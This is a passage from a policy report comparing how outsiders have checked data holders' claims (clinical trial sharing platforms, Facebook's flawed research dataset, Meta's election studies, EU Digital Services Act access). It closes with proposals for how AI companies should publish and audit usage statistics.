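After the reviews, Yale offered Medtronic's data to other researchers. It approved all four requests it received, but only two led to published papers. No requests arrived after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in 2015. These figures come from *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018), which YODA's leaders wrote with staff from Medtronic and Johnson & Johnson. YODA has offered data from Johnson & Johnson's trials under the same model since 2014.

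Two larger platforms offer trials from many sponsors. Drug companies have used ClinicalStudyDataRequest (CSDR) since 2013, and Vivli opened in 2018.

| | YODA | Vivli | CSDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews requests | Yale's reviewers | Varies by data contributor; some use an independent panel | Independent panel, after checks by the sponsor and the Wellcome Trust |
| Where researchers use the data | Secure platform; download by exception | Secure platform; download with permission | Secure platform |
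| Date of the figures below | August 2018 | October 2026 | April 2024 |
| Trials listed | 270 | 8,711 | 3,072 |
| Requests | 100 | 2,233 | 757 |
| Approved | 90 | 1,054 | 484 |
| Publications | 12 | 646 | 129 |

The figures come from Ross and colleagues, Vivli (2026) and CSDR's *Metrics* (2024). YODA has grown since 2018. It had granted 117 requests by early 2020, according to The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* (2020), and Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* now reports more than 500 available trials.

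YODA gives the sponsor the least say over who gets access. Applicants name their team and submit a research proposal. Yale's reviewers judge the proposal without knowing who wrote it or who is funding it, and Yale makes the final decision. Johnson & Johnson, which also isn't told the applicant's name, checks whether the data exist and whether it can remove identifying details. YODA publishes the reviews and the approved proposals, so outsiders can see how it treats requests.

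The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, provides the secretariat for CSDR's panel (*Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics*, 2020). Vivli lets each contributor set its own requirements (Vivli, *Request Data*), and contributors can choose to hand the review to an independent panel (Vivli, *News & Events*). A sponsor may therefore keep more control by joining Vivli than by joining YODA.

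A fully independent panel can decide who sees the data, but it can release only what the sponsor has agreed to offer. By 2018 researchers had asked YODA about 207 trials that were not on its list, and 83 of them (40%) were unavailable. Many of these were still running, had ended recently or fell outside the agreement with Johnson & Johnson. By September 2022 CSDR's sponsors had given negative answers on 1,034 of 1,791 unlisted studies (58%).

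YODA's users sign an agreement not to identify patients, share the data, or use it for anything except the approved project. They also may not use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes. That stops competitors and opposing lawyers from searching companies' files, but it also keeps out people with a strong motive to look for hidden harms. Researchers must tell the company about notable safety findings and send YODA a copy of any paper before publication. They are also expected to publish in a journal before discussing the results elsewhere, a rule that would have prevented Strauss from answering Anthropic within six days.

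Access usually takes months. CSDR took an average of 139 days from request to access in 2019, down from 200 in 2018. Siebert and colleagues waited longer, a median of 253 days, when they asked for trial data. For requests submitted in 2021, CSDR reports a median of five months, but this covers only four of 47 proposals. If the other 43 were still waiting when CSDR calculated the figure, the typical wait was longer.

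### Why much of the data goes unused

Reviewers reject few requests. YODA had rejected none by August 2018, although it asked for revisions to 36 of the first 100. Vivli has denied 281 requests, but researchers have withdrawn 865, or 39% of the total. Vivli publishes no breakdown of the reasons. Some researchers may have found that the data did not suit their question, and others may have given up because of the paperwork or the wait.

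Getting access does not guarantee a result either. Researchers had abandoned 19 (23%) of the 82 YODA projects that had received Johnson & Johnson data by 2018, because they lacked time or the statistical skill to work on the secure platform. Users complained that the platform was hard to learn and sometimes shut down, losing their work. They also had trouble uploading data from other sources, which is a serious problem for anyone combining trials from several companies.

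Lack of funding is another obstacle. Vaduganathan (2018) examined requests to CSDR for trials on heart and metabolic disease and found that half of the proposals had no funding. Only one proposal was for a reanalysis of the original study.

Checking published results accounts for little of the use of shared data, although it is one of the main arguments for sharing. At YODA, 24 of the first 100 requests listed it as a purpose, but applicants could list several. *Social media attention and citations of published outputs* (Anthony, Pellen and colleagues, 2021) found 89 papers published by the end of 2019 that used data from CSDR or YODA. Only three were reanalyses, including the one of Study 329. Some of YODA's 24 projects were probably unfinished then, and some confirmations may have gone unpublished.

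Researchers gain little professionally from this work. Anthony and colleagues compared the 89 papers with others in the same journals and found no significant difference in citations or media attention. Policy documents cited only six of the 89, one of them only in a list of excluded studies. But two of the three reanalyses were among the 20 papers that attracted the most attention, so readers may be more interested than researchers in checks on published results.

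The share of listed trials that anyone has used depends on how a platform builds its list. Ross and colleagues report that researchers had requested 68% of YODA's trials, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepare their data in advance. They credit YODA's policy of preparing data only on request. That policy does avoid wasted work, but YODA also added trials to its list because researchers had asked for them, which automatically raises its percentage.

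The platforms can still be useful despite low use. Most of the 89 papers addressed new questions or combined trials, as York and Oregon had. A company may also report its results more carefully if it knows someone could check them, though these figures cannot show whether that happens.

### Five teams rerun a German cancer trial

*Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a check requires even when the data holder is willing to help. Five teams of doctoral students tried to reproduce the results of a large German trial that added the drug oxaliplatin to standard treatment for rectal cancer. The original investigators supplied the data directly rather than through a platform, and a clinician and a coordinator from the trial explained it to the students.

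Most teams reproduced the main finding on how long patients survived without the disease returning. They also ran into several problems:

- The link to the protocol and code in the 2015 article no longer worked.
- The data came with German values and no guide to the variables, so the organiser had to write one.
- The article had mislabelled some subgroups. The teams could match its results by age only after moving the boundary between two groups by a year.
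- The shared data lacked 19 records on cancer recurrence that the investigators had added in their own analysis script.

None of this overturned the trial's conclusion. But the five teams together spent several hundred hours on the work, not counting much of their training. Experienced analysts would need less time, but they might have less help, since few trial investigators will spend a week answering questions about a ten-year-old paper.

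Burgwinkel and colleagues propose that investigators share a complete package with the data, including the protocol, analysis plan, code, a guide to the variables and details of the software. They want these files in permanent repositories so that the links keep working. They also suggest that trial registers list every attempt to reproduce a trial, which would make confirmations public even if no journal publishes them. Journals could set clear policies on reproducibility, and universities could train more people to do the work.

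They also expect AI to make checks much faster. They cite a system that rebuilds a paper's analysis from its text, code and supplementary files, which cut the time needed from more than 30 hours to about one. Such a system could remove much of the labour that discourages researchers from checking results, but it would not have supplied the 19 missing records, which the teams could get only from the original investigators.

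## Facebook's data for academics

In early 2020, Facebook gave academics a dataset that lacked about half of the company's American users. Unlike the students who reran the German cancer trial, the academics did not notice the missing records, and nobody found out for a year and a half. Facebook shared this data voluntarily. It also chose to work with academics on experiments during the 2020 US election, a partnership much like Anthropic's pilot. The European Union has since required the largest platforms to give researchers data, but by September 2026 no researcher had obtained private data under that law.

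### A dataset of 38 million links

In 2018 Facebook was under pressure because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg announced a plan to let academics study how people interact with posts and links, according to the New York Times report *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021). Social Science One, a consortium that academics founded that year, passed the data to researchers.

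The main release came in early 2020. According to the announcement reproduced in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* (Price, 2020), it held more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links. Users had shared each link publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. Researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to a link, broken down by characteristics such as country, age, gender and political leaning.

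In *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*, Messing (2020), whose team at Facebook launched the dataset, singles out its figures on views as unprecedented. People who read a false story without sharing it leave no public trace, so outsiders could not have counted them on their own.

The release contained only aggregate data. Facebook also used differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person clicked on a link.

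### How Giglietto found the missing users

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the most viewed content in its US news feed. Stepanov (2021) explains in the next edition, *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2021*, that the series lists the domains, links, pages and posts that appeared most often. Andrew Feinberg reported in the Independent that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the academic dataset with Facebook's public figures, found that they did not match, and told Facebook.

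Facebook had included only the US users whose activity on political pages showed their leanings. It told researchers that the data for other countries did not appear to be affected. On September 10, 2021, about 18 months after the dataset became available, the company apologised on a call with researchers. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reports that Facebook blamed a technical error.

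Giglietto could find the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures, in a public report, for a different purpose. Both sets came from Facebook, so his check was weaker than independent corroboration. If the company had calculated the public report from the same incomplete records, the two sets would have agreed and the error might have lasted much longer.

Social Science One had shared the faulty data with at least 110 researchers, and dozens of papers relied on the dataset, according to the Washington Post account quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Not all of the papers were wrong, since many did not use the American figures. ETCentric reports that about 30% of the researchers used those figures. Gary King, the Harvard professor who co-chaired the consortium, said nobody could determine the damage until Facebook supplied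 corrected data.

One researcher told the New York Times that "we shouldn't have trusted Facebook so much" and should have demanded more evidence that the data were valid. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor and former co-chair, called the error "a friggin' outrage" and said it showed the need for regulation.

### What the correction changed

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran one affected study, *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, in an addendum. They had published the original paper in July 2021, a few weeks before Facebook admitted the error. It compared Facebook's figures with a representative sample from the audience research company Nielsen to estimate how much the 100-share threshold distorted the dataset.

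| Clicks on Facebook links, December 2018 | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, all links | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
| Facebook dataset, original | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| Facebook dataset, corrected | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| Nielsen, only links in the Facebook dataset | 7% | 39% | 55% |
| Nielsen, only links with over 100 public shares in CrowdTangle | 7% | 42% | 51% |

The main finding held in the corrected data. Among links that people view, fake news is more likely than other material to get 100 public shares, so the 100-share threshold removes many ordinary links and makes fake news look more common. The original data overstated fake news's share of clicks by a factor of four, and the corrected data overstated it by a factor of about three. Facebook's staff repeated the analysis and got matching results.

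In this case, the threshold therefore distorted the fake-news share more than the missing users did. It raised the share from 2.5% to 7%, and leaving out the users raised it further, to 10%. But Facebook had disclosed the threshold, so Allen and colleagues could measure its effect by applying the same cut-off to the Nielsen sample, whereas they could not measure the effect of an omission they did not know about.

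Their first paper did contain a sign of the error. The Facebook dataset gave 10% where the two Nielsen estimates gave 7%, but the gap could have come from other differences between the datasets, such as phone and desktop use. The correction closed the gap. A discrepancy between two sources can have many innocent explanations, so it is easy to overlook a fault in one of them.

The worst-case formula for selective release would not have helped either, because researchers thought they had all the US users and would have set the covered fraction, f, at 1. If they had instead assumed that half the clicks were missing, the formula would have turned a published share of 10% into a range of 5% to 55%, which includes the corrected 7%.

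The missing users clicked on fake news less often, so the error made Facebook look worse, which makes deliberate manipulation an unlikely explanation. If the two halves had clicked equally often overall, the missing half's fake-news share would have been about 4%. The error shows that an honest company can supply badly misleading data.

Even the corrected dataset has a problem that varies over time. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, a later study by Giglietto, examines monthly totals of links, shares and comments in 46 countries from 2017 to 2021. It finds nearly identical trends in countries with very different politics, and attributes them to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered the chance that a link would reach 100 public shares. A researcher could easily mistake such a trend for a change in what people wanted to read.

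### Academics and Meta study the 2020 election

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced its second large project with academics in August 2020. The project brought together researchers employed by the company and 17 outside academics, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who co-chaired the academic team, told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking no money from Facebook "was crucial to our independence".

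Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics worked with versions that did not identify users. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Andrew Guess, one of the academics, used "de-identified primary data". The teams registered their hypotheses and methods before they analysed the results. Meta's researchers were co-authors of the papers, but the company had agreed not to block any paper because of its findings.

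This arrangement gave the academics more than Social Science One had. They could design experiments that changed what consenting users saw and compare those users with others randomly assigned to the ordinary feed, which let them test for causes as well as correlations.

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) recruited people through survey invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds, then switched some of them to a feed that showed the newest posts first. According to Tech Policy Press's primer on the studies, the team hypothesised, among other things, that a chronological feed would reduce both polarisation and knowledge of the campaign. People with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly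 over three months.

### The observer's verdict

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he and several of the researchers said that Meta had supplied almost all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

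In an essay in Science, Michael Wagner called the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. But he described the academics' freedom as "independence by permission from Meta" and concluded that the project was not a model for later collaborations.

These judgments are compatible because Meta could behave well throughout and still decide whether the project happened, what data was available for it and whether there would be another. The observer could report on how the company treated the academics, but his approval of one project is weak evidence of what Meta would allow in the next.

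Although the academics had the right to publish, they also had no control over how Meta described their work. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press reports that academics on the project disagreed with how the company presented the results. The word "alone" makes Clegg's statement easier to defend, but changing some users' feeds for three months cannot show how years of Facebook have affected a society in which almost everyone uses it.

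Other researchers also disputed the project's conclusions. A September 2023 letter in Science, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, challenged a paper by González-Bailón and colleagues that linked the news feed algorithm to greater political segregation. The letter accepted that the news people saw on Facebook was substantially segregated, but argued that the evidence did not show that ranking increased segregation overall.

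### Emergency changes during the experiment

A more serious objection to the chronological-feed study was that the comparison group's news feed had been temporarily changed during part of the experiment. Courthouse News reports that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's news feed at the start of November 2020 to limit the spread of unreliable election news.

In a letter about the study, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that Guess and colleagues failed to account for these changes, and estimate that the new algorithm cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. Readers of the study might therefore conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does, even though the experiment partly tested an unusually strict version.

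A made-up example shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose people see 100 items of misinformation with the usual algorithm, 76 with the emergency one and 90 with a chronological feed. A comparison made during the emergency would find that the chronological feed shows people 18% more misinformation than the algorithm, but in normal times it would show them 10% less.

Bagchi and colleagues' estimate shows that the algorithm's advantage was probably smaller in normal times. It does not establish that the advantage disappeared, because that depends on how large it was to begin with. The experiment began before November, so a reanalysis comparing the two groups week by week could help settle the question.

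The objection does not undermine the random assignment, so Guess and colleagues' comparison is still good evidence about the two feeds as they operated in late 2020. But the results may not apply to other periods. This includes the finding on political attitudes, because the comparison group used the altered algorithm for part of the study.

Advance registration could not have prevented this, because it fixes only how researchers will analyse an experiment, and the company can still change the product halfway through. Outside researchers need a dated record of such changes as well as the data.

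### Europe's legal right to request data

The EU's Digital Services Act partly answers Persily's call for regulation. Article 40 lets researchers request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There were 28 such services at the end of August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Before the act, researchers depended on voluntary programmes, which had been shrinking. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) mentions the high price of data from X, the closure of CrowdTangle and the faults in TikTok's research tool.

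Paragraph 12 of Article 40 lets researchers apply directly to the company for data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts. Paragraph 4 lets vetted researchers request data that only the company holds. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples.

Independent authorities called Digital Services Coordinators, rather than the company, choose which researchers can access private data. Each EU country has a coordinator, which assesses applicants and acts as an intermediary, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, makes most of the final decisions because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland. Researchers may apply through their own country's coordinator, which forwards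 the request. The Irish coordinator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to Mondaq.

Applicants must meet demanding conditions, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* from a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. They do not have to be based in the EU, but they must be free of commercial interests, show that they cannot get the data elsewhere, and have detailed plans for security and privacy. They must also apply separately for each platform. The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU or the company's efforts to reduce one. Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights.

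Researchers also have to know what data to ask for. The act requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the existing ones as highly superficial. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the act nor its detailed rules define "data", and argues that companies use this gap to narrow the term to anonymised, predefined aggregates. If regulators accept that reading, researchers would again receive company-built tables, as they did from Social Science One, and would again find it hard to notice what was missing.

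### No approvals after almost a year

Researchers have been able to apply for private data since October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them. Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Weller said that coordinators had still not approved any request.

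AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, made one of the first requests. It asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results, to learn how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this work. That appears to be a mistake, since Weller reported two weeks later that no requests had been approved.

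Some delay is unsurprising in a new system that has to protect private data, and coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants. But a researcher checking a claim about a product that changes every few months cannot wait a year for a decision.

The route to public data has been faster but uneven. The Weizenbaum Institute found that in the route's first year companies used inconsistent forms, stalled requests and supplied poor data. The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest services, fined X €120 million in December 2025 and has also accepted commitments from AliExpress. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines how the decision to fine X treats researchers' access. A company that stops cooperating with a voluntary partnership faces no comparable penalty.

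### ChatGPT comes under Article 40

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so no one had yet gained access to ChatGPT data under Article 40 in early December 2026.

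The classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that many ChatGPT conversations never involve a web search. The decision does not appear to separate search from chat, and the Commission has not settled whether ordinary chats are covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers might be able to study which news sites ChatGPT cites but not how it answers someone who describes suicidal thoughts without triggering a search.

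Even under a broad reading, outsiders could not check every figure OpenAI publishes. A study of ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health could qualify as research on a systemic risk, but a reanalysis of the share of messages about work probably would not. OpenAI could also ask the coordinator to amend a request that threatened its trade secrets or the security of its service, and the coordinator would decide whether to agree.

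## What the cases share, and rules for releasing AI usage data

European law may give researchers access to some of ChatGPT's private data from 2027, but most checks on AI usage figures will still depend on what companies choose to release. The table compares eight earlier attempts by outsiders to check a data holder's figures.

| Case | Who chose the data | Finest unit outsiders saw | Who ran the analysis | Who could withhold results | What changed afterwards |
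|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Anthropic | Totals for each country | Strauss | Nobody but Strauss | No public reply in later editions |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | Users who agreed to donate | Text of conversations | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Only the researchers | No known change at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pilot | Anthropic | Groups of conversations | Anthropic, using outsiders' questions | Anthropic could remove results but not block papers | Anthropic plans larger minimum groups |
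| Antidepressant trials | The FDA, which required every trial | Results of each trial | Turner and colleagues | Only the researchers | Articles on newer drugs were more accurate |
| Tamiflu | Roche and the EMA | Trial reports; patient records for one team | Two outside teams | Only the researchers | The EMA began publishing trial reports |
| Study 329 | GSK | Doctors' notes on each patient | Le Noury and colleagues | Only the researchers | The journal added a warning ten years later |
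| Medtronic's bone graft | Medtronic, through Yale | Records of each patient | Teams in York and Oregon | Medtronic had no known veto | Yale offered the data to others until 2015 |
| Facebook's link data | Facebook | Noisy totals for each link | Outside academics | Only the researchers | Facebook supplied corrected data |

Once outsiders had the data, companies could seldom stop them from publishing. The exception is Anthropic's pilot, where the company could remove results before its partners saw them. In the other cases, the data holders exercised control earlier, when they decided what to share, in how much detail and how soon.

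The level of detail in the data determined which errors outsiders could find. With country totals, Strauss could dispute Anthropic's interpretation of a trend but could not test the totals. The Study 329 team found suicidal behaviour missing from the published article because it could read what doctors had written. But even very detailed records don't show patients or users whom the data holder left out. Outsiders found those gaps by comparing two sources. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the journals, and Giglietto compared Facebook's academic dataset with the company's public figures.

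### Where the comparison with medicine holds and where it fails

Drug companies and AI companies have similar reasons to be selective about what they release. Both pay for research, hold the records and profit from a good result. Both reduce complicated records to categories, which can hide harm. SmithKline Beecham's dictionary classed suicidal acts as "emotional lability", and a chatbot company's classifier could file requests for help with a scam under "business writing".

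CDT argues that companies can share sensitive data safely because the FDA, it writes, makes drug and device companies share trial data with researchers without major risks to patients' privacy. The medical cases don't contradict the privacy claim, but researchers had much more trouble getting data than this suggests, and most requests in the three audits of clinical trials failed.

Chats are also harder to check than trials. A trial starts with a protocol and has a planned end, after which a regulator receives the full file. Chatbot conversations arrive continuously while the company keeps changing the product, and no regulator holds a complete set. The company can run thousands of analyses on the same logs without telling anyone, so outsiders have no list of studies from which to tell that one is missing.

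Unlike a trial, which follows patients to a measurable outcome, a chat log ends when the user closes the window. CDT describes someone who asks a chatbot to write an email demanding payment of a debt. The user could be running a scam or trying to handle an awkward conversation, and the log may not contain enough information to tell which.

Anonymity is also harder to protect in chatbot conversations than in trial records. Trial records consist mostly of measurements and short notes, so a sponsor can remove identifying details or make them less precise. People paste entire documents into chatbots, including source code and confidential business data, and describe their lives in ways that friends or colleagues would recognise without a name.

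Sorting conversations with a language model makes the results harder to check, because the model may give different answers on a second run, and the company may retire it. But the model also makes a recount less work. The Study 329 team had to read patients' forms one by one, whereas Anthropic could have a model answer a reworded question about each of 250,000 conversations.

Those patients' forms still existed more than 15 years after the trial, but chat logs may not last that long, because companies delete many of them to protect users. CDT notes that some business customers can choose to have nothing stored at all. Outsiders so have less time to check a usage figure, but they can ask for a new sample the next month, whereas repeating a clinical trial is expensive.

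### What AI companies disclose in 2026

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish an annual index that scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, but the questions changed too much for the two averages to be comparable. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, made 36 by altering or combining old ones, and kept only nine unchanged. They also deliberately made several questions stricter.

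The list of companies also changed. Four newcomers scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions the new criteria but still presents the fall as a decline in transparency. Individual disclosures are better evidence of decline. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

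Five of the questions concern usage data. They cover the channels for which the company has such data, the amount of use, what people use the model for, where they are, and how long the company keeps their data. Companies earned 25% of the available points on average:

| Points out of five for usage data | Companies |
|---|---|
| 5 | Writer |
| 4 | IBM |
| 3 | Anthropic |
| 1 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Midjourney, OpenAI |
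| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI |

A company can score well without releasing data that outsiders can analyse, because the index gives credit for explaining that it lacks some information and naming who holds it. Writer and IBM sell mainly to businesses, and both said they lacked information about how those businesses use their models, which probably accounts for some of their points. Anthropic scored three points, and its disclosures are more useful to a reanalyst because they include figures. OpenAI's single point probably understates what it discloses now, since companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before OpenAI published its consumer study.

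The nonprofit Partnership on AI published a more recent review, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya examined 13 developers for the review, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The review credits the leading companies with "significant" progress on sharing usage information. Its verdict on the other companies is unclear, because its summary rates their progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

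Pratt and Tanjaya found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies do report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the frequency of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. In the AI cases too, outsiders learned a lot about work and homework but very little about abuse.

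The law has done little to fill this gap. The EU's AI Act makes developers publish a summary of their training data, but Wan and colleagues find that it requires little other disclosure to the public. The code of practice that accompanies the act only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documents they prepare for regulators. Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers to describe their training data, as AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* notes. The state also has a separate law on the risks of the most advanced models.

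None of these duties requires a developer to publish figures on how people use its models. Partnership on AI adds that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure to governments, which does not help outside researchers. The main exception is the Digital Services Act, which provides a right to request data under Article 40.

### Announcing studies before running them

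Before an AI company runs the analysis for any usage study it intends to publish, it should post the question, products, dates, categories and main figure in a public register that it cannot later edit. This is worthwhile because, in the later group of antidepressant trials, sponsors published every registered trial but few of the unregistered ones.

Registering a study is inexpensive, although it lets competitors see what a company is studying. The main problem is that an AI company could easily get around registration. An analyst can run a study on stored conversations and register it only if the result is flattering, whereas a sponsor can hardly conceal a trial with hundreds of patients.

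To make this harder, companies should also commit to publishing the same set of figures every quarter, whatever they show, so that readers would notice if one were missing. The set should include some that might embarrass the company, such as the share of conversations its safety classifiers flag and the share in which the model refuses a request.

### What to publish with each figure

Each figure needs its denominator and a list of exclusions. The company should state how many conversations it started with and how many it removed at each step, including those from products it left out. The AI Observatory's results suggest how much harassment an undisclosed filter could hide. The users missing from Facebook's dataset are an even stronger example. If Facebook had published the number of Americans in the dataset, researchers could have compared it with the company's public user figures and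 might have spotted the gap at once.

The numbers are easy to produce, but companies can fairly object that publishing them would reveal how much business each product does. Rounded shares would solve most of this. Suppose 2% of the released conversations are misuse, and the company says only that the release covers "at least 95%" of all conversations. Readers can still work out that the true rate is between 1.9% and 6.9%.

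Companies should also publish the classifier's exact instructions, model version and error rates on real conversations. The unreliable "expressing" labels in the study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show why error rates are necessary. An overall accuracy figure is not enough, because readers need to know, for each important category, how many of the flagged conversations belong there and how many the classifier missed.

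Reviewers can estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points by reading 400 flagged conversations chosen at random. Estimating how many cases were missed takes far more work. If 0.5% of unflagged conversations contain misuse, reviewers who read 1,000 of them will find only about five cases. Based on that sample alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. A company should publish that range even if it is wide.

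The greatest drawback of this work is that someone must read private conversations. Publishing a classifier's instructions could also help people evade detection. That concern is serious for classifiers that block users or suspend accounts, but much weaker for those that sort conversations for research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published prompts for research classifiers. For enforcement classifiers, a company could publish the error rates and show the instructions only to an auditor.

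When a company changes a definition or a classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for at least one period. The rise in "augmentation" that Appel and colleagues reported shows why. Let A be the old classifier's result for August, B its result for November, and C the new classifier's result for November. The published change is then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B).

The first bracket is the change in use as measured by the old classifier, and the second is the effect of switching classifiers. Anthropic published A (47%) and C (52%). If B had been 50%, three of the five percentage points would have come from changes in use and two from the new classifier.

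An overlap requires the company to pay for one extra run before the old model disappears. It lets the company drop a bad definition without breaking the series. Some researchers will still object that keeping old definitions preserves old mistakes, since a label like "emotional lability" can be stable and wrong. An overlap can be expensive when people do the scoring, as in the Transparency Index, where one edition took the team a year. It would cost much less for a company whose model does the sorting.

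Finally, a company should state how much it withheld from each result and why. Anthropic did much of this in its pilot but did not give a separate count for each question. Adding these counts would have taken very little work because staff had already reviewed every group.

Some critics will probably quote the worst case as if it were the finding, and companies may worry about this. But if a company gives no figure, readers have no upper limit. A company can also narrow the range by letting an auditor see what it removed.

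### Who grants access, and who checks the logs

Companies should not choose which outsiders may check their claims. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) cites a study that found a "strong impression that access to OpenAI employees improves access to their programs". Anthropic likewise chose pilot partners it already knew, which was sensible for a first attempt but would be a poor permanent rule. Pfizer rejected a peer-reviewed reanalysis plan for lack of scientific merit, which shows how a company can use a reasonable-sounding test to turn away a qualified critic.

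An intermediary like Yale's YODA project should decide which proposals to approve, without knowing who wrote them. The company could object only on listed grounds, such as a specific risk to users, and the intermediary would rule on the objection. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a weaker version, in which a review board would give companies better advice by recommending proposals, but the companies would still have the final say.

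Intermediaries need staff and money, and they can be very slow, as the coordinators under the Digital Services Act have been. Approving researchers once for a whole programme of work, instead of for every question, would save time. An intermediary also cannot release data it does not have, so companies should agree in advance on the products and dates their data will cover.

Outside auditors should check the sample against the full logs, because researchers who receive only the sample cannot tell what is missing. The auditors would first compare the number of conversations in the company's research database with a count from a separate source, such as server or billing records. They would then pick conversations at random from the full logs and check that each could have entered the sample. Lastly, they would rerun the classifier and read enough conversations to measure its errors.

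The check for missing conversations needs few cases. If 1% of conversations were wrongly absent from the research database, 300 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If half the users were missing, as at Facebook, the first few checks would almost certainly reveal it. For this part of the audit, the auditor would only have to match record numbers, not read conversations.

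Reading conversations to measure classifier errors exposes private text to more people. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss a proposal for certified auditors who would work on the company's premises under strict confidentiality rules. The company would also have to keep the sample long enough for the audit, which may conflict with its promises to delete data. A fixed period of a few months, with exceptions for users who ask for deletion, would be a reasonable compromise. The auditor would then have to report how many conversations had been deleted from the sample.

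An auditor who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to report a serious problem. The intermediary should therefore appoint and pay the auditor, using fees from the companies, and change auditors from time to time.

Researchers also need a written guarantee that they can publish, without secrecy terms like those Roche offered the Tamiflu reviewers. In 2024 CDT argued that companies should not have final approval of research or suppress findings for harming their brand. Anthropic's pilot agreements largely met that standard, except that they broadly protected "confidential information".

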